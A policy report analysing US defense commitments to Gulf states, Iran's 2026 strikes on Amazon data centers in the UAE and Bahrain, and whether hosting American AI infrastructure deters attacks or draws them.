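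Qatar's part in American AI has been mostly financial. Its sovereign wealth fund was a significant investor in a $13 billion funding round for Anthropic in September 2025, and it later joined MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, in a $20 billion round for xAI. At the end of September 2025, Trump signed a security promise to Qatar that is the strongest any Gulf state has received. At the time, Qatar had no American AI campus on the scale of the UAE's.

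### The promises to defend

Trump's Executive Order 14353 of September 29, 2025, *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (Federal Register, 2025), made it American policy "to guarantee the security and territorial integrity" of Qatar against external attack. Under the order, the United States will regard any armed attack on Qatar's "territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" as a threat to its peace and security. It will respond with "all lawful and appropriate measures", including military ones if necessary, and the Pentagon must maintain joint contingency plans with Qatar.

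The order does not define critical infrastructure or mention AI or data centers. This hardly matters for a drone strike on a data center in Doha, since a strike on any building there would be an armed attack on Qatari territory, but stealing model weights from the data center would not be an armed attack.

CSIS's *Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* calls the guarantee to Qatar unprecedented for an Arab country but says the next president could easily reverse it. The order directs American officials, and under a clause near the end, no one has a right to enforce it against the United States. The word "appropriate" also lets the president of the day decide how to respond. Associated Press' *Trump signs EO vowing to defend Qatar* reported at the time that it was unclear what weight the pledge would carry.

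Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Defense Agreement with the United States in November 2025. The White House summary describes easier access for American defense companies, Saudi money to offset American costs, and Saudi recognition of the United States as the kingdom's primary strategic partner. The summary includes no American duty to defend the kingdom. The Senate has not approved the agreement as a treaty, so a later president could probably withdraw from it without Congress. The Council on Foreign Relations noted, though, that Congress has a say over the F-35 fighter jets that Trump agreed to sell alongside the agreement.

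Bahrain's agreement is older and more specific. Under the Comprehensive Security Integration and Prosperity Agreement of September 2023, the United States and Bahrain must meet immediately at the most senior level if either faces external aggression or the threat of it, and then decide on a response. The agreement is legally binding, but it requires only consultation, and the response could be economic or political. The Senate did not vote on this agreement either.

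The UAE has the biggest AI campus in the Gulf but the weakest American security commitment. Washington named it a Major Defense Partner in September 2024 and concluded a framework for closer military cooperation and defense trade. The status does not oblige the United States to defend the country.

The United States has not promised in any published text to defend a data center or any other AI site in the Gulf. A site's protection therefore depends on whatever Washington has promised the host country.

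| State | American commitment | Does it bind the United States? | Who can end it | Data centers or AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Executive order, 2025: treat an armed attack as a threat to American security and take "appropriate" measures | It directs American officials; Qatar cannot enforce it | Any president, alone | Not named; "critical infrastructure" covered but undefined |
| Saudi Arabia | Strategic Defense Agreement, 2025: no duty to defend in the White House summary | Not to defend the kingdom, on the summary's terms | Probably any president, without Congress | Not in the defense summary; a separate AI memorandum has no defense promise in the summary |
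| Bahrain | Security agreement, 2023: consult at once and decide on a response | Yes, to consult | Probably any president, without Congress | Not named in the clause on aggression |
| UAE | Major Defense Partner status, 2024: closer cooperation and arms trade | Not to defend the country | The executive branch | Not named |

### Did AI investment buy protection?

Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations has called AI "the mother of all insurance policies". Shortly before the 2026 war with Iran, Semafor wrote that the Gulf states were betting that Washington would back their security if they became critical partners of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Semafor considered the bet untested and suggested that Qatar and Saudi Arabia had won their agreements through traditional diplomatic lobbying.

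The written promises fit the lobbying view better than the insurance argument. Qatar has the strongest guarantee and the UAE one of the weakest, the reverse of what one would expect if countries received guarantees for hosting AI. Bahrain's agreement and the UAE's partner status also predate the AI deals of 2025. Four countries are too few to prove much.

The Qatari order cites Qatar's hosting of American forces, support for security operations and mediation in conflicts, and does not list investment or technology as reasons. An attack on Qatar seems to have prompted the order. Semafor connects it to Iran's strike in June 2025, while the Associated Press connects it to Israel's surprise attack on Hamas leaders there. The Israeli attack is the more likely cause, since it came only weeks before Trump signed the order.

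Saudi Arabia is the best evidence for Cook's view, because its defense agreement and AI memorandum came in one package. *Nvidia in the Gulf* calls the arrangement "AI investment qua protection money". But the package also included nearly 300 American tanks, F-35s, civil nuclear cooperation, critical minerals and the pledge of almost $1 trillion, so it is impossible to tell how much AI contributed to the defense agreement. Washington may also have been responding to the mutual defense pact that Saudi Arabia had signed two months earlier with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons.

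Military cooperation seems to have helped the UAE get the chips. When the United States upgraded the UAE's export status in July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the country's defense partnership and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

Personal business ties are another possible explanation for the chips. *Nvidia in the Gulf* cites a Wall Street Journal report that representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who oversees Abu Dhabi's AI program, paid $500 million for 49 percent of a cryptocurrency venture led by the Trump and Witkoff families. They bought the stake shortly before Trump's inauguration. There is no proof that the purchase affected American policy, and it could hardly explain the guarantees, since the UAE did not get one.

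A weaker version of Cook's argument could still be true. A written promise raises R in the patron's choice, the harm to Washington from breaking its word. Hosting American AI could instead raise V, the country's value to Washington, even without a written promise. *If Compute is the New Oil* makes a similar prediction, arguing that dependence on Gulf data centers will bind the United States to the region more tightly than American strategy acknowledges, much as oil once did.

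The comparison with oil has limits, some of which CSIS points out. Computing power depends on chips, software and energy as well as buildings, so no single producer can embargo it as oil exporters once did. In the Gulf, the United States controls the chips. Oil fields also can't be moved, but a company that loses confidence in Abu Dhabi can build its next data center elsewhere if it finds enough electricity.

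Sites outside the Gulf may be getting harder to find, which would strengthen the Gulf states' bargaining position. The Arab Gulf States Institute's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. In an Annenberg survey, local opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. If companies have to move a large share of their computing abroad, a Gulf site will be worth more to Washington than it was when the two sides signed these deals.

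### What Washington has offered since the war

The war began on February 28, 2026, and Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. As Iran's attacks continued, the United States, Jordan and the six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) declared that they stood united in defending the Gulf states' citizens and sovereignty, according to The Daily Tribune's *Iran’s Attacks Threaten Gulf Stability, Joint Statement Says*. The GCC's members are Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman.

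In June the United States and Iran reached an agreement to end the war, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio went to the UAE, Kuwait and Bahrain to defend it. Gulf governments found its concessions too generous, including a proposed $300 billion fund, according to Slattery's *Rubio kicks off Middle East trip as allies seek answers on Iran* (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that some also feared Washington would leave them out of the talks. Rubio called relations with them rock solid. At a June 25 meeting in Bahrain he repeated the "enduring U.S. commitment to GCC security" (Iran Watch, *Joint Statement Following the Ministerial Meeting*, 2026), a phrase that adds no new U.S. obligations.

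Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* presents the tour as evidence that AI infrastructure now matters to Washington alongside oil, shipping lanes and military bases, though it acknowledges that Iran and the Strait of Hormuz remained central. The allies' complaints were about the terms of the peace, and better access to chips does little to address them. Two weeks after the tour, the UAE got its upgrade on chips anyway. The United States also ended its restrictions on support for the UAE's drone programs, a change that may do more for the country's security than the chips will.

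The UAE had also joined Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on AI and the security of its supply chains, six weeks before the war. Members sign a declaration on cooperation over chips, computing power and critical minerals. By the time CSIS wrote, there were ten signatories, including Qatar. The UAE Embassy lists Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia as participants, and all four have defense treaties with the United States. Membership makes the UAE part of the same supply chain but does not entitle it to the same defense.

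The most recent American measure affects what Gulf hosts can sell. On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department put into effect the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires exporters to get a license to supply advanced chips to foreign data centers that rent out significant amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, classes this as an end-use control, a restriction based on what the buyer does with the chips. G42's exemption from licensing does not override end-use controls, so G42 too would apparently need a license if it took on such customers. The department also warned that it could downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. If downgraded, the UAE would lose what it gained in July.

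## What happened when Iran attacked data centers in the Gulf?

The war began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel bombed Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck back at Gulf states that host American bases, and within two days its drones had damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn 2026) reports that these are generally believed to be the first deliberate airstrikes on data centers. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* makes the narrower claim that nobody had used physical force against a public cloud before. The narrower claim is safer because Russia and Ukraine had already treated each other's data centers as strategic targets.

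### The first strikes

Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, groups its data centers into regions. Each region has several "availability zones", separate sites that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. The UAE region has three.

Something hit one of the UAE zones at about 4:30 p.m. Dubai time (4:30 a.m. Pacific) on March 1. An Amazon notice quoted by 404 Media described "objects that struck the data center, creating sparks and fire". Firefighters cut the power, including the backup generators, while they put the fire out. Drones also directly hit a second Amazon facility in the country. RUSI's account says the drones arrived before sunrise, which matches the Pacific time but not the local time.

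Sources disagree more seriously about when Iran first damaged the Bahrain site. RUSI gives the morning of March 1, while CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) gives April 30. Amazon's notices, copied by the outage tracker Pingoru in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), point to the morning of March 2. Amazon began investigating errors in one Bahrain zone at 8:56 a.m. local time that day, when it was still the evening of March 1 in Seattle. It first blamed a local power problem, but about 18 hours later it said a drone strike near the facility had damaged its infrastructure.

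The April 30 date probably comes from a later notice, in which Amazon warned that restoring its operations in Bahrain and the UAE would take several months. According to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, a spokesperson confirmed that the warning concerned the problems that began in March.

### More strikes, and threats of others

Later in March, drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again. Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* (2026) reported that nobody had confirmed whether a drone hit the site or came down nearby.

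Iran also published threats. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful branch of its armed forces, issued a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. RUSI describes what seems to be the same list, which the Iranian news agency Tasnim published as "legitimate targets" and which also included IBM and Oracle. In April an Iranian video included a threat against Stargate UAE, the first part of the planned Abu Dhabi campus. Amazon and Bahrain's government have confirmed damage only at other sites.

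At the end of March the IRGC again said it would target American companies. A day later an Iranian strike damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain, according to *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). The strike apparently hit the headquarters of Batelco, the country's leading telecommunications company, which manages Amazon systems there (*Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*, Business Today, 2026). Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company facility after an Iranian attack but did not name the company. The Financial Times linked the attack to Amazon, citing a person familiar with the situation.

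Fighting eased in the early summer. Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum of understanding in June, and a US official later told RFE/RL (*US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*) that the two countries had agreed to stop tit-for-tat attacks and let ships pass safely through the Strait of Hormuz. But in July, President Trump declared the ceasefire "over" and both sides resumed their strikes.

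On July 21 the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026), in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, could not verify the claim. Amazon declined to comment to CNN, which reported that satellite images showed extensive damage to the facility. The images suggest that Iran hit the site hard, though some of the damage may date from the spring.

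Iran issued another warning in October, when Iranian state television's *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (Press TV, 2026) said that more American "aggression" could put data centers, AI facilities and undersea cables across the region at risk. By then Iran was threatening American property in the Gulf to deter American attacks on Iran.

### What Amazon's customers lost

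Amazon's March 3 notice listed structural damage, broken power supplies and water damage from the firefighting. Two of Amazon's three UAE zones were badly impaired, and the third was running normally except where its services depended on the other two. A company that had followed the usual backup plan of spreading its systems across two zones could have lost both at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that zones protect customers against a local failure, and that customers are responsible for their own backups further away.

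Rented servers, file storage, databases and the console customers use to manage them all became unreliable. This disrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. The News International reported that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's platforms and mobile app went down, though the bank blamed a region-wide IT disruption and did not directly mention Amazon. Reports give few figures for the public's losses, and none gives a total for failed transactions or the money businesses lost.

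Amazon advised customers to move their work to the United States, Europe or the Asia Pacific, depending on their "data residency requirements", rules that keep certain data in a country. RUSI thinks this challenges the idea that keeping data at home makes a country safer, since the customers best placed to recover were those who could move their work abroad. It cites Ukraine, which kept expanding its digital public services under Russian attack. A bank whose regulator forbids storing customer records abroad can't easily make such a move.

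Pingoru marks the Bahrain incident as resolved on April 21, after 50 days, but the region had not recovered. Amazon had stopped posting regular public updates on March 3 and was contacting affected customers directly instead. A second Bahrain zone failed in April and took the whole region offline, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*.

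On September 15, more than six months after the first strike, Amazon announced that some data was permanently lost. It could not restore data stored only in its Bahrain region, because the damage covered more zones than its backup design could withstand. In the UAE, the permanent loss was limited to one zone. Amazon was still trying to recover the other two, including the one that had been working normally in early March, according to its notice, which StatusGator reproduced.

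Most customers had already moved by then, using backups or data they could still reach. The permanent losses therefore fell on customers with no copy elsewhere. Amazon has not said which strike destroyed the data. The July attack probably interrupted little service because the Bahrain region had been offline since April. But it may have ruined equipment that engineers still hoped to recover.

### Iran's stated reasons

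Iran's main justification is Amazon's work for the American military. After the March strikes, the Fars news agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain facility "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. According to a Telegram post after the July strike, Iran hit Amazon again because it provides cloud services for American military intelligence.

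Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share the Pentagon's $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract. The military's Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, runs on Amazon's cloud. Kahn cites reports from several news organizations that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which also runs on Amazon's cloud, for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the strikes on Iran.

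None of this shows that military work was running in the buildings Iran hit. A cloud company can run a customer's programs in any of its regions and does not publish which customers use which region. RUSI thinks Iran very probably did not know whether the American or Israeli military was using these sites, and Kahn reports that outsiders do not know whether the attacks affected American military computing. Iran could therefore have had little confidence that the strikes would weaken American forces, so RUSI interprets them mostly as a message to the companies and governments that support those forces.

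The same uncertainty weakens Iran's legal argument. Under the laws of war, a data center that serves both soldiers and civilians can be a lawful target, but only if the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. RUSI doubts that the attacks would meet this test even if the Amazon sites had handled some military work, because so many civilian services depended on them. It also notes that the United States and Israel have attacked civilian infrastructure in Iran, including digital infrastructure.

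Iran gave a second reason for the July strike. The IRGC called it a response to American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. The two reasons are compatible, since the strikes on Darkhovin explain why Iran retaliated that day and the military contracts explain why it chose Amazon.

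Iran probably had motives it did not announce. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a peaceful place to invest, hurt companies that drive the American stock market, use up scarce air defense missiles and remind ordinary people of the war when their banking apps stopped working. Hitting a data center run by Alibaba or another Chinese company in the Gulf might also have frightened investors, but hitting an American one put pressure on Trump as well. Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, told CNN that from Iran's point of view Amazon "might as well have an American flag painted all over it".

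It is less clear than Fars suggests that the first Bahrain strike was deliberate, because Amazon reported that a drone landed near the facility rather than on it. RUSI's case for deliberate targeting concerns the UAE, where drones directly hit two buildings large enough for them to find easily.

### What the United States did in response

The United States was already bombing Iran when the first drone hit an Amazon data center, so it is hard to identify a separate American response. The best candidate is an attack on an Iranian data center, which CNN describes as a response to Iran's strikes on data centers in neighboring countries. The target was probably the Tehran data center tied to Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank, that was struck on March 11.

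CNN's wording suggests the strike was retaliation in kind, but CNN quotes no American official giving that reason. The campaign could have targeted Iranian banks and communications even if Amazon had not been attacked. If the United States had said it struck the bank's data center because Iran struck Amazon's, its motive would be clear, and Iran would have known what response to expect to a future attack. The attack in Tehran did not prevent further strikes on Amazon in Bahrain.

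American officials did not mention data centers when they explained the US strikes in July. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had already carried out strikes on ten straight nights when Iran attacked Amazon on July 21, so the campaign can't have begun as a response to that attack. Central Command said the strikes were meant to weaken Iran's ability to attack commercial shipping. The joint declaration with the Gulf states in the first phase of the war likewise promised to defend their citizens and sovereignty, but did not promise to defend American companies' buildings.

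American forces fought Iran over its nuclear program, its missiles and the Strait of Hormuz, and any protection the data centers received came from the wider war effort. Nobody has shown that the United States used force specifically to defend them. Helima Croft, head of global strategy at RBC Capital Markets, drew a broader conclusion, telling CNN that the attacks highlight how far the United States is willing to go to defend the companies involved.

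Iran's attacks are also a poor test of whether an American promise to protect a data center would work in peacetime. Deterrence depends on how much extra damage the attacker expects to suffer for attacking the data center. In March, Iran was already under heavy bombardment, so it had little reason to expect that sparing Amazon's data centers would spare it other damage. A country at peace with the United States would have much more to lose by attacking one.

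### Where the war stands in December 2026

The war had not been settled as of December 7. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that talks had stalled despite the June memorandum, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that weekend that "there is no trust." The two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the opening weeks. The United States says it is blockading Iranian ports, while Iran says it controls the Strait of Hormuz and is still attacking ships there.

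Diplomacy had looked a little more hopeful a month earlier. In early November, Iranian talks with Qatari mediators produced altered proposals but no breakthrough (Reuters, *Iran says contacts over ending war continue*, 2026). Trump then called new American attacks "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026). The October warning about data centers still stands, so the danger to the Gulf sites depends partly on whether these talks succeed.

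### Did the strikes frighten investors?

Analysts agree that Iran's attacks hurt Amazon's customers but disagree about whether they hurt the Gulf's plans to become an AI hub. Croft said the attacks "work to undermine confidence" in an important region for AI investment. Reddie expected foreign companies to think twice about building there if they feared nobody could protect their property. Some in Washington called the Gulf's AI plans a catastrophic miscalculation and proposed moving AI work to safer places.

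Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, is the main proponent of the opposing view. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman 2026) argues that Iran wanted to make company boards question whether the Gulf was stable enough to invest in, and that "it did not work". Soliman's reason is that the war has not changed the Gulf's advantages in money, energy and location.

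Money is the strongest part of the case. A gigawatt of AI computing costs $30 billion to $50 billion, and Gulf sovereign wealth funds can afford that and invest over generations. Governments in the region treat AI as essential to their economies after oil. Soliman argues that states often invest more in an industry when it is threatened. Soliman's examples are Ukraine's defense technology, South Korea's industrial drive after Washington signaled a partial troop withdrawal in 1969, and Taiwan's chip industry, which grew under decades of Chinese threats.

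These comparisons are imperfect because South Korea and Taiwan built industries around their own companies, which had strong reasons to stay. The Gulf needs American chips and wants American cloud companies, which can build in other countries. Iran has also destroyed equipment in the Gulf, whereas Taiwan has faced threats of attack.

Soliman concedes part of this. Large cloud companies answer to shareholders who dislike long outages, and in May most of them were saying little about their plans, with some waiting to see what happened. Soliman replies that Gulf governments often fund these projects, which reduces the companies' risk. Industry contacts also said that work could speed up quickly once the outlook was clearer, which would depend heavily on when the war ended and whether Washington and Tehran reached a lasting agreement. Seven months later, the two governments had not reached one.

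The Gulf's energy is still cheap, but Soliman warned that mutual attacks on power plants would pose a much greater risk. Such attacks had not happened by May. If the IRGC's account of Darkhovin is accurate, the United States hit an unfinished power plant there in July. Iran said it attacked a data center in response.

The Gulf's location matters less than Soliman suggests. A signal's round trip to South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds from the Gulf, compared with 150 to 200 from the American East Coast. Serving South Asia from the Gulf therefore saves at most 175 milliseconds, a tiny fraction of the time a chatbot takes to write a long answer.

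Investors' behavior supports Soliman's view, at least up to the summer. The investment firm Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund would go ahead. In July, Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry* found no sign of a large-scale pullback in technology investment. Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way told Alhurra that American cooperation with the Gulf on AI would probably continue because it is among the most important parts of the relationship. Croft and Reddie described what investors might do and did not name any canceled projects.

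However, a company can delay a project without announcing it, so a few months without cancellations prove little. Soliman made the main argument in May, before the fighting resumed and before Amazon admitted that data had been permanently lost. In a shorter July article, *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* (2026), Soliman rejected the critics' belief that nobody knows how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory.

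Much of the dispute depends on what Iran was trying to do. Soliman is probably right that Iran had failed by the summer if it wanted to drive AI investment out of the Gulf. But if it wanted to disrupt daily life and make siding with Washington more damaging, a few drones and missiles achieved a good deal, including shutting down an entire Amazon region for months. RUSI allows for several aims at once, while Soliman judges the strikes mainly by their effect on investors.

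Amazon's choices may be better evidence than Gulf governments' announcements. In September it told customers in the UAE that it was replacing the damaged infrastructure. In its message to Bahrain, it promised long-term support and another update in early 2027 but did not mention rebuilding.

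## Do American data centers protect the country that hosts them or make it a target?

Before the 2026 war, Gulf governments were betting that hosting American AI would make Washington more willing to defend them. After Iran's strikes, critics argued that the data centers had drawn attacks on the host countries. Both can be true, because a data center may give a rival more reason to attack and the United States more reason to respond.

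### The shield argument

If American companies train models or serve customers from Abu Dhabi, an attack on the UAE threatens something Americans use, so the country is worth more to Washington (V in the patron's choice). The attack may also destroy American property and kill American staff, which gives a president a reason to respond even without a treaty. A rival that understands this will think an American response is more likely, and will leave the host alone if it thinks a response is likely enough.

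Shortly before the war, CSIS described how such a stake might grow as Washington came to rely on the Gulf to expand AI quickly and the Gulf states relied on American technology to diversify their economies. War on the Rocks had gone further in October 2025, arguing that as the United States closed or consolidated bases in the Middle East, American-backed data centers were taking over the "quiet work that bases once signaled".

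This reasoning is weaker when the data center is easy to replace. A company that can move its customers' work to Virginia loses money but not much else. A rival that fears the Americans could also spare the data center and attack the rest of the country. Soldiers on a border stand in the path of an invading army, but drones aimed at a port need not pass near a data center.

The United States may not go to war over an attack abroad even when its stake is very large. In 2019 drones hit two Saudi Aramco oil facilities and disrupted nearly half of the kingdom's production, according to CSIS. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed the attack, and Washington blamed Iran. President Trump imposed sanctions and sent troops and air defenses to Saudi Arabia, but he did not bomb Iran. The Saudis restored production within weeks, which made restraint easier. Still, a host that expects the United States to bomb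 whoever attacks a data center is expecting a stronger response than Saudi Arabia received.

### Taiwan's silicon shield

The best-known argument of this kind concerns Taiwan, whose factories make almost all of the most advanced chips. The journalist Craig Addison popularized the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book, and President Tsai Ing-wen used it in 2021. The argument is that the factories deter an invasion because the United States would fight to protect the chip supply, and because China needs the chips too and would damage its own economy by invading.

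Critics answer that China's claim to Taiwan is political, and that leaders who regard the island as their own territory might accept the economic loss. American export controls have also cut China off from many of the best chips, so it has less to lose than it once did. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, which will gradually reduce American dependence on the island. Taiwan's factories might even tempt China to invade. The political scientists Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in 2021 that Taiwan threaten to destroy them, so that China could not hope to capture them intact. China had also refrained from invading for decades before the chip industry mattered, so its restraint since then is weak evidence of whether the factories deter it.

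A data center in the Gulf protects its host country less than a chip factory protects Taiwan. The owner could have installed the same chips elsewhere. Iran loses almost nothing when Amazon's servers burn, because American sanctions largely shut it out of American cloud services. China might lose more from an attack on a foreign site where its own companies rent computing power, but the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule makes such rentals harder, which gives China less reason to want those sites intact.

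### The magnet argument

The opposite argument is that an American site increases what a rival gains from attacking the host. In the earlier example, an attack was worth 10 to the rival and an American response would do 100 of damage. Suppose a new data center raises the rival's estimate of the chance of a response from 8 to 12 percent. The expected damage rises from 8 to 12, and the rival holds back. But if hitting the host also becomes a way to hurt the United States, the attack may be worth 15, and an expected damage of 12 is no longer enough to deter it. The site protects its host only if it raises the expected damage by more than it raises the value of the attack.

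Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* blames the hosts' alignment with Washington. The UAE's G42, which gave up Huawei equipment to get American chips, became one of only two non-American companies on the IRGC's target list. Iran did not target Chinese data centers in the Gulf.

Such a site is also easy to find. Days before the April truce, an IRGC general published satellite images of the Stargate UAE campus. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls large data centers extremely costly to secure against physical attack. Joe Dominguez, the head of the American power company Constellation, asked in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* who would insure a $20 billion facility "that can be taken out by a $5,000 drone". One drone would rarely destroy a whole site, but cheap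 drones appeal to an attacker because they can do expensive damage while killing few Americans, which gives the American public little reason to demand a war.

The American data centers probably affected which buildings Iran hit more than which countries it attacked. Iran would almost certainly have attacked the Gulf states even without Amazon's data centers there. Those states also host American bases, and CNN lists refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions among Iran's other targets. By Soliman's figures, about 400 Iranian missiles and drones had got past the region's defenses by May 6, and only a handful hit data centers.

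The data center could matter much more for a host with no American bases. Cloud companies move work across borders, so an army's computing may run in a country that has taken no part in the war. UNIDIR warns that a government trying to cut off its enemy's computing might strike data centers in neutral states.

The UAE does not seem to be relying on American ownership to protect its data centers from Iran. Six people told Reuters that the war had led it to revise its plans for the 5-gigawatt campus, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites would replace the single campus. The UAE would have less reason to break up its flagship project if it were confident that American ownership would deter Iran.

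### Do small forces work as tripwires?

The argument that American data centers protect their host country is modeled on the military tripwire. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling asked what the few thousand American troops in West Berlin could do against the Soviet army, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would leave Washington no graceful way to stay out of the war.

The political scientists Reiter and Poast, in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), doubt that tripwires work this way. Archives opened since Schelling wrote suggest that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev planned to invade West Berlin, so the garrison had no attack to deter. Reiter and Poast argue that forces deter when they are large enough to change the local military balance. If they are smaller, an attacker may hope to win before reinforcements arrive, leaving the patron to choose between fighting a costly war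 to retake the territory and accepting its loss.

Their main evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September the North Koreans estimated that only 500 to 2,400 Americans remained. Stalin approved the invasion in the spring of 1950, on condition that the North win before the Americans could "come to their senses".

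The comparison is suggestive, but troop numbers weren't the only thing that changed between the two decisions. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and the Communists won China's civil war, and either event could have made Stalin bolder. Reiter and Poast do address another explanation, a January 1950 speech in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson seemed to leave South Korea outside the American defense perimeter. They reply that Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a smokescreen. In their remaining case, a counterfactual, they argue that a large British force in Belgium would have deterred Germany in 1914, when Britain had no troops there.

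The United States did fight for South Korea in 1950, so Stalin's gamble on a quick victory failed. That was little comfort to South Koreans, who had wanted the American response to be predictable enough to prevent the war.

Reiter and Poast also list American deaths that did not lead to a larger war. After attacks killed American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people, and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. Slack is less skeptical of tripwires. In a University of Chicago dissertation on when they deter conventional war, Slack argues that other scholars underestimate the political power of a small force, which costs relatively little to deploy.

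Survey experiments test the theory's claims about public opinion. In one, described in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018), the political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward showed 1,200 online participants five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. They randomly varied 15 features of each scenario to estimate how much each feature changed support for American intervention.

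| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand American troops in the victim country | No troops | About +3 |
| Tens of thousands of American troops there | No troops | About +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | About +5 |
| Even odds of success | Almost certain success | About −6 |
| Probable failure | Almost certain success | About −15 |
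| Several thousand American casualties expected | Several hundred | About −8 |
| More than 10,000 American casualties expected | Several hundred | About −17 |

The presence of troops mattered far less than the expected result and cost of the war. Ten times as many soldiers also made no visible difference, which counts against the view that a larger garrison commits the public more firmly.

In these scenarios the attacker had not yet hit the American troops. Musgrave and Ward tested hypothetical attacks on deployed troops in two further experiments, reported in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). The attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and the increase seemed to come more from a wish for revenge than from concern for America's reputation.

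Other surveys give the tripwire theory a little more support. Reiter and Poast cite an experiment by Michael Tomz in which a president threatened an invader and then did nothing. Participants disapproved more strongly if they read that the early fighting had killed 20 Americans. None of these surveys measures what a president would do or what a rival expects. But they make it hard to claim that public anger would force a president to fight.

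### Can servers do the work of soldiers?

Musgrave and Ward studied attacks on soldiers, so applying their results to data centers takes some guesswork. But if even attacks on troops produce only a modest desire for revenge, an attack that ruins equipment and kills nobody should usually produce less, which is discouraging for host countries.

Washington has sometimes used force over damaged property, however. In October 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, an Iranian missile hit a Kuwaiti oil tanker sailing under the American flag and wounded 18 of its crew. Three days later the US Navy destroyed two Iranian oil platforms. The United States had publicly committed itself to protecting such tankers by putting its flag on them and sending warships to escort them, and Iran had challenged that commitment. A company's sign on a data center does not commit the government in the same way.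 Washington responded more mildly in 2019 to the attack on the Aramco facilities, which had no American flag.

Investment in a data center might still signal American commitment, as spending on a foreign base can. But much of the money often comes from the Gulf, and the American share belongs to companies, which can write off the loss and leave. A president can order soldiers to stay but has much less control over where companies such as Amazon build next.

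Data centers also fail Reiter and Poast's test, because servers do nothing to stop an invasion. They would pass only if the patron stationed air defenses or troops beside them, and then those forces would provide most of the deterrence.

The host is less protected if the company keeps copies of its data in other countries and can move its work within hours, because both the company and Washington then lose little when one site goes down. The host would be best protected if its site did work that Americans urgently needed and could not do anywhere else, but an enemy would also most want to destroy such a site.

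### When may an army attack a data center?

The law of armed conflict applies equally to both sides, whoever started the war. It allows attacks only on military objectives. A building qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time.

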